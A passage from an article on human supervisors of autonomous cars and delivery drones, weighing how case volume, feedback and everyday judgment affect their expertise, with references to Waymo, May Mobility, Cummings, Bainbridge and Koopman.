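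The available figures partly support this reply. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If only the puzzling moments in those miles reach the assistant, he may handle more of them in a month than a taxi driver does in years. If a serious emergency occurs once in 15,000 flight hours, an operator flying one drone would wait more than seven working years for one, while someone supervising ten would encounter one in less than a year. Cummings defines experts by the variety of conditions they have handled, and by that definition a busy supervisor could become more expert than a pilot.

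Handling many cases is not enough to maintain expertise if the people handling them never learn how they turned out. A Waymo assistant advises one car and moves on to another. Unless someone replays the case later, the assistant may never discover that the car rejected the suggestion or that a better one was available. Bainbridge thought such expertise develops only with feedback, and May Mobility's reviews provide some.

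Part of what makes people useful in a crisis may not come from their job. After a Waymo car got stuck in Austin, Koopman credited human drivers in general with an "amazing ability to muddle through" new situations, in Axios' *Future of Mobility*. Like the customer in Michigan who foresaw that a drone would hit a wire, a supervisor with no flying experience could see that a boy is about to run towards a parcel. Supervisors will keep that kind of understanding even if they never fly. They are more likely to struggle when the height reading contradicts the picture and they have to decide which to believe before the battery runs out.
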